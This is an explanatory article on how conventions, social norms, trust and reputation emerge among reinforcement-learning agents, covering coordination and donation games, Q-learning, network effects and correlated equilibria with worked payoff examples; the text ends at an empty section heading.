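# How social norms and conventions emerge among reinforcement-learning agents, and what trust and reputation do for them

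## What are conventions, norms, trust and reputation among learning agents?

A convention is a shared solution to a coordination problem that each member of a group prefers to follow as long as most others do. A social norm is a shared pattern of behaviour maintained by approval and disapproval, so that members who break it are penalised even when breaking it would otherwise benefit them. Philosophers and social scientists have long asked how either can arise when nobody designs it. Computer scientists study the same question in populations of artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions, receive a numerical reward for each and adjust what they do next. An early example, *Emergence of social conventions* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1997), simulated a basic coordination game from the philosopher David Lewis, varying how much memory the agents had and how often they updated.

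Lewis's book *Convention* (1969) describes a convention as a regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination problem. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls this account still arguably the received view in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) gives driving on the right in the United States as an example of a convention, and eating and sleeping as things everybody does that are not conventions. Driving on the left would work just as well, but drivers keep right because the oncoming cars do. The law also requires it, but a driver on an otherwise empty road without police would still keep right on seeing headlights. A convention doesn't need an agreement either. David Hume's eighteenth-century example was two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke without promising each other anything.

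Not littering is different, because even when everyone on a street prefers it clean, each person saves a little trouble by dropping a wrapper, whatever the neighbours do. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in *The Emergence of Norms* (1977) that people in such a situation cannot easily reach the outcome they all prefer without "a norm, backed by appropriate sanctions", which Sunstein quotes in the review *Where Do Norms Come From?* A sanction is a punishment or reward that one agent gives another for its behaviour.

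Cristina Bicchieri's commonly cited 2006 account explains social norms in terms of expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Social Norms* (2011) summarises it as follows. People prefer to follow a norm on condition that they believe enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it and may sanction them if they don't (a normative expectation). Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a regular behaviour but not a norm in this sense, because people don't do it on condition that others do.

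In *The hidden economy of esteem*, Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit report an old worry about norms, using the example of littering. If free-riding explains why people do not keep the streets clean of their own accord, it should also explain why no effective norm against littering exists, since each person would rather leave the chore of scolding strangers to somebody else.

### Two games

Two payoff tables show the difference precisely. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to the player who picks the row, and the second is the payoff to the player who picks the column. The first table is a coordination game between two drivers.

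| | Other drives left | Other drives right |
|---|---|---|
| **Drive left** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **Drive right** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

Neither action is better in itself. If a share p of the other drivers keeps left, driving left has an average payoff of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 and driving right has an average payoff of 1 − 2p, so left is the better choice exactly when p is above one half. Everyone driving on the left is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice, and so is everyone driving on the right.

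The donation game is a social dilemma, where each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. A donor can give up c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. If both players are donor and recipient at once, with c = 1 and b = 5, each gets 4 when both cooperate and 0 when both defect. When only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 5.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
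|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting yields 5 points against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, while cooperating yields 4 and −1. If p is now the share of cooperators, the same calculation as for the drivers gives an expected payoff of 5p − 1 for cooperating and 5p for defecting. Defecting is better by one point whatever p is, so it dominates, and an agent is tempted to defect even when it knows that everyone else cooperates. Both players therefore defect and get 0 each, when they could have had 4 each by cooperating.

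Bicchieri claims that a norm turns the second kind of game into the first. Suppose that whoever defects on a cooperator loses 2 points to the disapproval of onlookers. Defecting on a cooperator now yields 3, less than the 4 from mutual cooperation, so universal cooperation is an equilibrium. Universal defection remains one too, because defectors incur no penalty when nobody cooperates, and a lone cooperator still gets −1. Any penalty larger than c has this effect. The penalty need not come from outside, since on Bicchieri's account a person may comply simply because others' expectations seem legitimate.

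So a norm, once in force, is structured much like a convention, which is one reason writers conflate the two. Ullmann-Margalit herself wrote of "coordination norms", such as driving on one side of the road, and held that social pressure supports these too. Sunstein doubts that the attempt to distinguish coordination norms from conventions succeeds. Someone who waits for friends at the wrong New York station might feel stupid, he argues, but shame would be excessive.

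When computer science papers blur the distinction between norms and conventions, they usually do so by definition. *Norm emergence in multiagent systems* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2019) defines a norm as "behaviour that is common in a society", with no mention of disapproval. *The Emergence of Norms via Contextual Agreements in Open Societies* (Vouros, 2015) treats norms as social conventions and leaves obligations aside. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) notes that the literature often blurs the distinction, then uses the words interchangeably, which is harmless in a model without sanctions.

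Even a review that draws the line carefully can lose it. Cordova, Taverner and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review of norm emergence in multi-agent systems*, screened 304 articles and kept 39. Their typology makes the handshake a convention, giving up a bus seat to an elderly person a social norm and the seatbelt rule a law, but when they turn to artificial agents they give the choice between left and right on a virtual road as an example of a social norm. A result about "norm emergence" may thus concern nothing harder than the drivers' game, and it is worth looking at the payoffs before reading anything about cooperation into it. (The categories do leak in real life. Cordova and colleagues describe how bowing in Japan began as a courtly gesture and hardened into something people feel obliged to do.)

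### Learning from reward

Game theory shows which patterns of behaviour would be stable, given the right expectations. It does not show how people come to have those expectations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges of Bicchieri's account. Reinforcement learning offers one possible, fairly simple mechanism. An agent tries actions, observes the rewards and comes to favour the actions that have produced high rewards.

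In the simplest version the agent keeps one number for each action a, written Q(a), as its running estimate of what that action pays. After taking the action and receiving a reward r, it updates the estimate:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

The term in brackets is the error, the difference between the reward the agent received and the reward it expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the agent corrects in each update. For example, a driver with Q(left) = 0.5 and α = 0.1 keeps left and meets another driver who also keeps left. The reward is 1, so the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. If the other driver had kept right, the reward would have been −1 and the estimate would have dropped to 0.35. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Occasionally it picks at random, which researchers call exploration, because it can't reassess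 an action it never tries.

An independent learner applies this rule only to its own observations and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. But those agents are learning too, so the environment can change as their behaviour does. Suppose 70 per cent of drivers keep left. Driving left then gives an average reward of 0.4, and Q(left) drifts towards 0.4. If the other drivers' experiences meanwhile push the share down to 30 per cent, the average reward for driving left falls to −0.4. The road and the payoff table have not changed, but the agent's estimate is now out of date.

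Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. The usual proofs that a learner of this kind reaches correct estimates assume that the odds stay fixed, which they don't here. With α = 0.1, an agent needs about seven tries of an action to close half the gap between an old estimate and a new average. A larger α shortens the lag but lets one unlucky meeting swing the estimate. The learning also forms a loop, because each agent's choices are part of what the others are learning about.

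Many experiments need more than a single repeated choice. A Markov game models several agents acting in a changing environment, each with its own reward. In each state of the environment, every agent picks an action, and the actions together set the odds of the next state. Each agent must learn a policy, a rule that assigns actions to situations. Sontuoso (2024), in *Mathematical frameworks for the analysis of norms*, describes a Markov game in which agents move about a two-dimensional grid, see only part of it, collect berries and may punish one another. A separate Q for every possible view of the grid would be unmanageable, so each agent uses a deep neural network, a trainable function that maps what the agent observes to an action.

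The two payoff tables above are Markov games with just one state. Other models fall between this and the opposite extreme. In Toshiharu Sugawara's *Emergence and Stability of Social Conventions in Conflict Situations*, for example, the game continues until the agents resolve a conflict. Conventions for resolving the conflict emerged through reinforcement learning, but their stability and efficiency depended on the payoffs.

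### Trust, reputation and motive

In a social dilemma, how well an agent does depends heavily on its partner. Trust is an agent's own estimate of how likely a partner is to cooperate, together with its willingness to take a risk on that estimate. An agent whose partner helped in eight of ten meetings might put the chance of help next time at 0.8 but still refuse to risk much on it. Reputation is what others record or say about an agent's past behavior, and it is available even to agents who have never met that agent. It often spreads through gossip, in which agents pass assessments of third parties to one another.

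A partner's reputation can influence how much an agent trusts it, particularly when they first meet and the agent has no other information. But trust and reputation can easily differ. One bad experience may lead an agent to distrust a partner whom everybody else praises, and a false rumour can damage the reputation of an agent whose regular partners trust it completely.

Reputation gives a selfish agent a reason to help strangers. Within a single donation game, defecting still earns one point more than helping, but if later partners help only those known to have helped others, a helper may gain back several times that point. Biologists and economists call this indirect reciprocity. It requires a rule for turning observed actions into good or bad reputations, and such rules can differ. Refusing to help a known cheat, for instance, might earn an agent a bad reputation under one rule and a good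 one under another.

Researchers who study indirect reciprocity call a rule of this kind a "social norm". Sontuoso's review opens with Bicchieri's definition of that term but later describes models in which a "social norm" determines how agents judge observed behaviour. "Assessment rule" is the safer name, because the members of a population could all agree on who is good and who is bad and still hardly ever help anyone.

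What an agent wants is a separate question from what it knows about its partners. A simple way to describe motives is to suppose that the agent maximises

own reward + w × others' reward

where w is the weight it places on how others fare. A benevolent agent has a positive w, a selfish agent has w = 0, and a malevolent agent has a negative w, so that another's loss counts as its own gain. In most of the literature, according to Morris-Martin and colleagues, the programmers make their agents selfish, and these cooperate only where that is the sole or the easiest way to a higher payoff.

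In the donation game, cooperating costs the agent 1 and gives the partner 5, so it changes the weighted total by 5w − 1. With w above 0.2, cooperation is the better choice even against a defector. With w = −0.5, the advantage of defecting grows from 1 point to 3.5, and the agent would also give up a point of its own to destroy more than two of somebody else's. The drivers' game is much less sensitive to the weight. A match is worth 1 + w to the agent and a clash −(1 + w), so even an agent with moderate ill will prefers to match, unless w falls below −1.

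In larger groups, the definition of w has to specify whether "others' reward" is a sum or an average. For an agent with nine companions, a weight of 0.1 on the sum equals a weight of 0.9 on the average, so values of w from different experiments are not directly comparable.

Benevolence can look like a norm from the outside. A hundred agents with w = 0.3 in the donation game will cooperate almost without exception once they have learned the payoffs, but none of them does so because the others cooperate or would mind if it didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against this confusion, since a social preference is a stable disposition, whereas the preference to follow a norm depends on what one expects of others. It is just as easy to mistake a selfish agent for a benevolent one, because a selfish agent may help reliably for the sake of its reputation and stop when nobody is keeping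 track of its behavior.

### When has a norm emerged?

The most common test of whether a norm has emerged is the share of agents that follow it. *Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards* (2022) cites an early standard from James Kittock, which counts a norm as emerged once at least 90 per cent of agents have converged on the same action. Morris-Martin and colleagues found that 90 per cent was the usual threshold in the work they surveyed. A few studies required 100 per cent, and one required only that an action have more followers than any other. An earlier survey, from 2011, found thresholds from 35 to 100 per cent.

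These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the game. With two actions, one of them always has at least half the population, so a threshold of 35 per cent would be met before any agent had learned anything. Reaching the same threshold with ten actions might be a real achievement. Full agreement can also be impossible if agents keep exploring. If each agent picks at random between two actions in a tenth of its choices, the highest expected share for either action is 95 per cent.

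A head count also doesn't measure how long a norm lasts. Cordova and colleagues require a significant share of the population to follow the norm consistently and expect others to comply. They also require stability, since a population that swings between two behaviours has not settled on either. But Morris-Martin and colleagues found little or no mention of how long the required share must persist. In most studies, researchers declare a norm as soon as the count reaches the threshold and assume that it will last.

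Neither measure distinguishes a social norm from a convention or a habit, so researchers look at what happens to deviants. The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed in 1986 that a norm exists where individuals regularly act in a certain way and others punish them when they do not. This is a much better test for a social dilemma, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some difficulties with it. Some norms carry no sanctions. In a repeated dilemma with only two actions, defection is both the offence and the only available punishment, so an observer cannot tell whether an agent that defects is offending or punishing. A norm can also be in force when hardly anyone complies with it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving hunter-gatherers among the Ik hunted alone to avoid sharing their prey. Few people were sharing, but the trouble they took to avoid it makes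 sense only if the norm was still in force.

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose to settle such cases by intervention, without assuming anything about what goes on inside the agents. They first check that behaviour in the population has become more uniform. Then they remove the agents' ability to affect what others have at stake and see whether the regularity disappears. If animals in a dry country all drink at one water hole, they will keep doing so even when they can't affect each other, so their behaviour was never a norm. The hundred benevolent donors would also keep giving, so their behaviour isn't a norm either. A regularity that survives the intervention may still be a norm, though, because people may go on following a norm that others no longer enforce, so the experimenter also has to know the history.

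The last step is to run the system again many times from similar starting conditions and check whether the outcome varies, because a norm could have turned out otherwise. High-frequency trading firms put pressure on one another to be fast, but Anagnou and Salge do not count their speed as a norm, because competition always pushes it towards the same physical limit. They contrast this case with a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, in which reinforcement-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to hold prices above the competitive level and to punish undercutting with temporary price wars, and over 1,000 runs with identical parameters they arrived at different prices.

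Driving on the left or right is a textbook case of this arbitrariness, so Anagnou and Salge treat it as a norm. By Axelrod's test, it would be a norm only if other drivers punished people for driving on the wrong side, and a collision would not count as punishment.

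## How do independent learners settle on one convention?

The drivers' payoffs favour neither left nor right, so a population that starts out evenly split needs a chance imbalance, which can be very small, to tip it one way. When a share p of the population keeps left, left earns 2p − 1 on average and right 1 − 2p, as before. At p = 0.5 both sides earn 0 and nobody has a reason to change. If chance carries p to 0.6, left earns 0.2 and right −0.2. The agents' reward estimates move towards these averages, some of those on the right switch, and each switch makes left more attractive to the rest. At p = 0.7 the gap between the two sides has doubled from 0.4 to 0.8. Physicists call this symmetry breaking, because the population ends up on one side under rules that favour neither.

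If 100 agents each toss a coin for their first side, the larger camp has about 54 members on average. A single agent can't detect so slim a majority from a handful of meetings, but it doesn't have to. Suppose that all the agents keep to their side for ten meetings and then adopt whichever side they met more often, staying put after a tie. With 54 per cent on the left, about 48 per cent of the agents will have met mostly left-drivers, 28 per cent mostly right-drivers and 24 per cent equal numbers of each. After they switch, the expected share on the left is 61 per cent. Another ten meetings take it to 77 per cent, and ten more to 98. (In so small a population, bad luck can occasionally reverse the lead in the first round.)

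### The first simulations

*On the emergence of social conventions* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1997) describes a similar rule, which it calls highest cumulative reward. Each agent adds up what each action earned within its memory and switches when the other action's total is higher. In the two-action coordination game, this amounts to copying the majority of one's past partners, since an agent that drives left and gets −1 can infer that the other car was on the right.

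Shoham and Tennenholtz did not allow rules that mention particular actions or agents. Otherwise the designer could write "drive on the right" and there would be nothing to study. They had in mind cases like a factory where all the robots must use the same one of two interchangeable widgets, neither of which existed when the designer programmed the robots.

They proved that the probability of agents following this rule reaching a convention approaches 1 over time, and that the agents never leave a convention once they reach it. The convention is permanent partly because these agents never explore. To see how long agreement takes, they simulated 100 agents with random starting choices, drawing one random pair to play the game in each iteration. With full memory, more than 85 per cent of the agents agreed within 800 iterations in 3,010 of 4,000 runs. That is quick, because 800 iterations give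 each agent only 16 meetings on average.

Shoham and Tennenholtz showed that no rule that relies on an agent's own history can do much better, because the number of iterations must grow at least in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of agents. The last few agents who started on the wrong side cause the delay, since the random draw has to reach each of them at least once. With a well-chosen memory, the simulated agents all agreed in fewer than 3n log n iterations. Using natural logarithms, that is about 1,380 iterations for 100 agents, or 28 meetings each, and about 20,700 for 1,000 agents, or 41 meetings each. A population ten times as large therefore needs only about 50% more meetings per agent.

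Agents did best with a short memory, covering the last 2n to 3n iterations, or four to six of an agent's own meetings. Agents that wiped their memory whenever they switched conventions also did better than agents that remembered everything, succeeding in 3,298 of 4,000 runs. Forgetting is a crude remedy for non-stationarity, because old meetings are evidence about a population that has since changed. In these simulations, waiting for more evidence before reacting only slowed agents down.

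Shoham and Tennenholtz let agents see what their partners chose and copy the most common choice. Giving these agents more actions to choose from reduced the number of successful runs, but less than proportionally. The number of actions had to grow more than fourfold to halve the number of successful runs, and more than eightfold to cut it to a third.

An agent that sees only its own rewards finds it harder to learn which action is most common. With ten actions and a random start, a given action finds a match in a tenth of meetings and earns −0.8 on average. An action that 12 per cent of agents happen to choose earns −0.76, a difference that is hard to notice, and a mismatch doesn't reveal which of the other nine actions the partner chose. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence*, report that most existing methods become very slow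 or fail to converge when agents have many actions.

The convergence proof also covers a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection pays −2, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets −3. Under the highest cumulative reward rule, everyone eventually cooperates, although each agent could gain by defecting. Defectors who keep meeting one another accumulate negative totals for defecting, so they switch to cooperating, which has a total of 0 if they haven't tried it lately. In practice this took so long that Shoham and Tennenholtz considered the rule useless for most applications of this kind. The result also depends on where zero lies. Adding 3 to every payoff would leave the dilemma strategically unchanged, but mutual defection would then pay 1 and the agents could go on defecting indefinitely. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledge that their reliance on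 positive and negative rewards is debatable.

### Reinforcement learners with random partners

*Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* (Sen and Airiau, 2007) gave agents standard learning algorithms. Each agent repeatedly plays the same game, with a different partner each time, and observes only the games it takes part in. It can't tell its partners apart, so it has to learn one policy for all of them. Sen and Airiau called this "social learning" to distinguish it from learning against a single fixed opponent. The distinction matters because a proof that two learners converge when they play only each other doesn't show that a population will converge when partners keep changing. Sen and Airiau varied the population size, the number of actions and the mix of algorithms. They also found that two groups that seldom interact can develop different norms.

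A follow-up paper, *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies* (Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, 2008), compared learning algorithms in a population of 225 agents on a 15-by-15 grid. Pairs of agents played a driving game in which each got 4 if they chose the same side of the road and −1 if they chose different sides.

| Learning rule | How an agent chooses | Iterations until a norm emerged |
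|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Takes the action with the highest reward estimate, but explores in a tenth of its choices | About 100 |
| WoLF ("win or learn fast") | Shifts the probability of each action, faster when it is losing than when it is winning | About 1,000 |
| Fictitious play | Gives the best reply to the frequencies of its partners' past actions | About 50,000 |

Mukherjee and colleagues counted a norm as having emerged once the average payoff reached 3.5, which requires nearly every agent to have learned the convention. Random driving yields 1.5 and perfect agreement yields 4, but because Q-learners keep exploring, even a population in which every agent has learned the convention averages only about 3.53.

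Shoham and Tennenholtz drew one pair per iteration, but here every agent plays at least once, so the iteration counts are not comparable. The Q-learners therefore needed about 100 updates each, several times the 16 to 28 meetings above. Fictitious play was by far the slowest, although agents using it observe their partners' actions and know the payoff table. The extra information did not make them faster, at least in this game and with these settings. Vouros cites earlier studies in which Q-learners also outperformed agents using the highest cumulative reward rule.

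Left and right each won in roughly the same number of runs, as the symmetry of the game suggests. *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions*, an earlier workshop paper by the same three researchers, reported the same result, averaging over 50 runs.

Later researchers mostly changed who meets whom and what the agents may share. Yang and colleagues describe studies that put agents on more realistic networks or let neighbours decide collectively. Their own method divides the population into clusters, each with a supervisor that collects its members' experiences and sends back rules and suggestions. It produced norms faster than earlier methods across a wide range of games, but its agents no longer learn from their own experience alone. *Modeling the Emergence and Convergence of Norms* (Brooks, Iba and Sen, 2011) instead derives mathematical predictions that numerically match large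 simulations.

### When the better convention loses

Left and right are equally good conventions, but in many other cases one convention is better than another, and learners often settle on the worse one. Suppose that playing A yields a reward of 4 if the partner also plays A and 0 if not, while playing B yields 3 if the partner also plays B and 2 if not.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
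| **Play A** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **Play B** | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |

Everybody would be better off if everybody played A. But if a share q of the population plays A, then A earns 4q on average and B earns 2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q, so A is the better reply only when q is above 0.6. Learners who start at random start near q = 0.5, where A earns 2 and B earns 2.5, so the same feedback that settled which side of the road to drive on leads them towards B. If 100 agents each choose their first action by tossing a coin, the chance that more than 60 per cent start with A is less than 2 per cent.

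Game theorists call B risk-dominant because it is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose A or B. A is efficient, or payoff-dominant.

That argument depends on the starting point. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) showed that, given enough time, a run of mistakes can move even a population that began with everyone playing A to the other convention. In Young's model, each player gives the best reply to an incomplete record of what others did in the past, but occasionally chooses wrongly. When these mistakes are very rare, the population typically spends almost all of its time at one particular convention, which Young called stochastically stable. In two-action games of this kind, it is the risk-dominant one.

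A simplified example shows where the asymmetry comes from. An agent looks at ten past choices in a population that has settled, where each choice has a 5 per cent chance of being a mistake. If the others play A, the agent abandons A only when it sees at least five mistaken Bs, but if they play B, it abandons B only when it sees at least seven mistaken As. Seeing five or more mistakes in ten is about 780 times as likely as seeing seven or more. This ratio grows as mistakes become rarer, reaching about 20,000 at an error rate of 1 per cent.

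It also makes the wait longer. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a sample misleads the agent into leaving A about once in 41 million draws, and many more than one agent must switch before a new convention takes hold. Young's result therefore describes where a population ends up eventually, and a real population might not last that long. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) reached a similar conclusion from a model in which the more successful strategies spread while random mutations keep disturbing them.

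Independent learners lack the payoff table and the record of others' actions that Young's players have, but in simulations they settle on the same convention. Zschache (2017), in *The Explanation of Social Conventions by Melioration Learning*, simulated groups of 50 agents that kept only the average past reward of each action and explored in a tenth of their choices. In one family of games, agreement on A was worth 10 points and agreement on B was worth less, but B was the safer choice whenever agreement on it was worth more than 4. In those games the groups settled on B, even though agreeing on A would have earned them as much as 4 points more per meeting. Pairs of agents were much less predictable and often settled on the riskier convention. Another learning rule from economics, the Roth-Erev model, moved in the same direction as the groups, but so slowly that in some games a million interactions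 were not enough.

High penalties for failing to coordinate can also drive learners to a worse convention. Yang and colleagues give the example of a game with three actions, a, b and c. When both agents play a or both play c, each earns either 8 or 12 points, but an agent that plays a against c loses either 20 or 40. Agreeing on b earns 0 or 14, and an agent that plays b never loses more than 5 against a or c. If the two values are equally likely in each case, an agent whose partner picks at random loses about 6.7 points on average by playing a and gains 2.3 by playing b. Agents therefore learn to avoid a and c, the two best conventions, before they have had a chance to agree on either.

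People seem to do better than the simulated agents. Zschache notes that human groups in experiments tend to reach the efficient convention even when it is the riskier one. The participants knew the payoffs and could find out what others had chosen, so they could see what they stood to gain and aim for it. Zschache had no experiments in which people learned only from their own rewards, so whether they would then get stuck like the simulated agents is an open question.

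### Conventions that follow a signal

In some situations the agents need to do different things. For example, two cars may reach a crossing at the same moment, and each driver can stop or go. Game theorists call this the game of chicken.

| | Other stops | Other goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Go** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver's best reply is now to do the opposite of what the other does, so a chance majority shrinks. If 60 per cent of drivers stop, stopping earns 2.2 on average and going earns 2.4, so some drivers switch to going, and the population drifts back to an even split. There, both actions earn 2 on average, and a quarter of all meetings end in a crash. This is the mixed equilibrium, in which each driver in effect tosses a coin. More learning doesn't help, because the drivers are all in the same position and have no way to tell who should go.

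Independent learners need something that distinguishes them from each other. This can be the situation itself, as when one driver has the other car on the left and the other driver has it on the right. In Mukherjee and colleagues' 2008 model, agents learn a separate policy for each of these roles, so "give way to the car on your left" can become a convention.

A traffic light does the same job. If it shows green to one driver and red to the other, with equal chances, and both obey, each driver gets 4 half of the time and 1 the other half, an average of 2.5. A driver who sees red knows that the other will go, so stopping gives 1 and going gives 0. A driver who sees green knows that the other will stop, so going gives 4 and stopping gives 3. Neither driver gains by disobeying alone, so no enforcement is needed.

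This is a correlated equilibrium, which the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced. Each player receives a signal, and following it is the best reply given what it implies about the other players. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' actions are statistically independent.

A light can do better by sometimes showing red to both drivers, since two stopping drivers get 3 each. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, calculates how often it can do this before drivers stop obeying it. If the light shows double red with probability b and never double green, the average payoff is 2.5 + 0.5b. But as b rises, a red light becomes a less reliable warning that the other car is coming. Once b exceeds one third, a driver who sees red knows the other driver is more likely than not to have red too, and does better by running the light.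 The best light that drivers will still obey therefore averages about 2.67.

A signal helps more when the payoff for going against a stopped car is higher. If that payoff were 5 instead of 4, the mixed equilibrium would yield only 1.67, while the plain alternating light would yield 3.

Puelma Touzel builds on a theory by Bryce Morsky and Erol Akçay, published in 2019 as *Evolution of social norms and correlated equilibria*. A norm has two parts: a prescription, which is a rule for how to act on each signal, and a description, which is an expectation of how the other agent will act. With two signals and two actions, there are four possible prescriptions and four possible descriptions, which gives 16 norms. A norm is rational if its prescription is the best reply to the behaviour it describes. It is consistent if the prescription is still the best reply when the other agent holds the same norm.

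"Always go, and expect the other to stop" is rational but not consistent, because two drivers who both believe it will crash, whereas "obey the light, and expect the other to obey it" is consistent. Morsky and Akçay proved that only consistent norms can be evolutionarily stable, meaning able to resist small numbers of agents with other norms. Their theory includes neither disapproval nor the belief that others will disapprove, so what they call a social norm is usually a convention in the stricter sense. The description, which is what an agent expects others to do, is much like Bicchieri's empirical expectation.

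Drivers could just as well go on red and stop on green. With the plain alternating light, two drivers average 2.5 each if they share either code and 1.5 if their codes differ. The light therefore turns the game of chicken into a coordination game about how to read it. If 60 per cent of drivers obey the light and the rest do the reverse, obeying earns 2.1 and reversing 1.9, so a chance majority reinforces itself, as it does on the open road. Double reds favour obeying, because two drivers who go on red will then sometimes collide. In Puelma Touzel's analysis, a substantial share of the possible starting points lead to the reverse code only when double reds are fairly rare.

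However, this theory models selection among norms rather than individual learning. Puelma Touzel uses replicator dynamics, equations in which a norm's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. The equations represent agents who meet, compare payoffs and adopt the norm with the higher payoff. Each agent therefore starts with a complete rule for every signal and can find out the payoff of another agent's rule. An independent learner has no such information and must build its response to each signal from its own rewards.

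Independent learners seem able to settle on one convention. Suppose a learner keeps separate reward estimates for red and green, and a share f of the others obey the alternating light. On red, stopping earns 3 − 2f and going earns 4 − 4f. On green, going earns 4f and stopping earns 1 + 2f. In both cases, obeying is better exactly when f is above one half, so learners who follow their reward estimates should move towards the majority's code. Puelma Touzel also cites mathematical results by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, among others, on adaptive procedures that lead individual players to correlated equilibrium.

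Someone still has to install the traffic light, or the agents have to find another signal to replace it. Puelma Touzel suggests that agents could use the actions they observed in the previous round. Real agents would also have to discover which of their many observations to treat as a signal, whereas the theory assumes they have already done so.

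## What keeps a convention in place, and what overturns it?

Once most drivers keep left, a driver who tries the right does worse and soon switches back. If any agent can meet any other, this feedback is enough to keep a convention in place without punishment. On a network, agents meet only their neighbours, so the feedback favours whichever convention is common nearby, and two conventions can persist side by side.

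Yang and colleagues simulated two groups of 100 agents and varied how often members of one group met members of the other. When more than 20 per cent of meetings were between groups, both groups always ended up with the same convention. Below that, some runs ended with a different convention in each group. Established conventions should withstand much more contact. If the two groups have different conventions and an agent meets outsiders in a share x of its meetings, following its own group's convention earns 1 − 2x, so it has no reason to switch until x exceeds one half. Contact probably matters more while conventions are forming, because the leading action in each group then has only a slim majority.

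### Clusters and their borders

Suppose 100 agents stand in a ring and each meets the five nearest agents on either side. A block of left-drivers is next to a block of right-drivers. An agent deep inside a block matches everyone it meets and earns 1. The last left-driver before the border has five neighbours of each kind and earns 0 whichever side it drives on. The next one in has six left-driving neighbours and four right-driving ones, so it earns 0.2 by staying and would earn −0.2 by switching. Only agents within five places of the border meet anyone from the other block, and only the one right at the border can switch without earning less. The border therefore drifts back and forth by chance, and one block can take a long time to disappear.

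In *Social Instruments for Robust Convention Emergence*, Villatoro, Sabater-Mir and Sen (2011) call these local agreements subconventions. They found that subconventions delay general agreement on regular networks, such as the ring, but don't prevent it. On irregular networks, the border between two subconventions can last indefinitely. One cause is a structure called the "claw". In a simple claw, one agent is linked to three neighbours who have no other links, and has a single link to the rest of the network. If these four drive right and everyone else drives left, the agent in the middle matches in three quarters of its meetings and earns 0.5, while its three neighbours match every time, so none of the four would gain by switching.

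Villatoro and colleagues studied populations of 100 agents on scale-free networks, where a few agents have very many links and most have few. About 99 per cent of these networks had not reached full agreement after a million time steps, whichever of three learning rules the agents used. Most of the population agreed fairly quickly, so the usual threshold of 90 per cent agreement would have hidden the problem. Claws and similar structures appeared in 74 per cent of the networks. If the 99 and 74 per cent figures describe the same set of networks, these structures can't explain every failure.

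Conventions form less reliably on small-world networks, which combine dense local links with a few long-distance ones, than on scale-free networks. Marchant (2017), in *Convention Emergence and Destabilisation in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated Q-learners choosing among ten actions. In every run on scale-free networks, 90 per cent of the agents came to prefer the same action. On small-world networks, only 54 to 92 per cent of runs reached that level of agreement within 10,000 steps, depending on the size of the population. When Marchant let the long-distance links reach further, every run reached it, presumably because the clusters were less isolated.

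### Rewiring, observing and supervising

Villatoro and colleagues gave their agents two tools for dissolving subconventions. One is rewiring, in which an agent that has failed to coordinate with a neighbour too many times drops that link and makes a new one. Agents at the border between subconventions fail most often, so they rewire first. If m actions are equally common, a randomly chosen partner matches only one time in m. Linking to an agent recommended by a neighbour worked better, and having a central system pick a matching partner worked best, although Villatoro and colleagues included it mainly for comparison.

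Rewiring reduced convergence time most where agents had few neighbours, because an agent with 30 neighbours has to replace many more links before its surroundings change. On scale-free networks, neighbours' recommendations also tended to break the network into disconnected pieces. This removes the mismatches, but agents in a disconnected piece have no reason to adopt the general convention.

With observation, an agent occasionally looks at the latest actions of up to ten others and reinforces the most common one. Even a little observation cut convergence time drastically, especially on networks where agents were many steps apart. Observing their own neighbours helped agents least, because an agent at the border between conventions saw the same split it already experienced. Observing random agents, or a random agent and its neighbours, helped more because it showed them what was common elsewhere.

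Villatoro and colleagues then combined the tools, so that agents rewired only after recognising, through observation, that they were at a border or in a claw. On regular networks this was no faster than plain rewiring, but when agents had little tolerance for failure it needed as few as half the new links. On scale-free networks it was faster and finally produced full agreement, but required more rewiring. The researchers had identified the claws themselves and programmed the agents to test for them, so the agents did not learn to recognise them.

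Another approach is to pool experience through the collective decisions and supervised clusters mentioned earlier. Yu and colleagues developed both, and Yang and colleagues extended the use of supervisors. With supervisors, the shape of the network had little effect on convergence time. In each of four games, the averages for grids, rings, random, small-world and scale-free networks differed by at most 13 rounds, and all of them lay between 122 and 163 rounds. Supervisors are also better targets than ordinary members for anyone trying to impose a convention. When Yang and colleagues replaced some supervisors with agents that always chose the same action, the population adopted that action sooner than when they replaced ordinary members.

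### How many fixed agents does it take?

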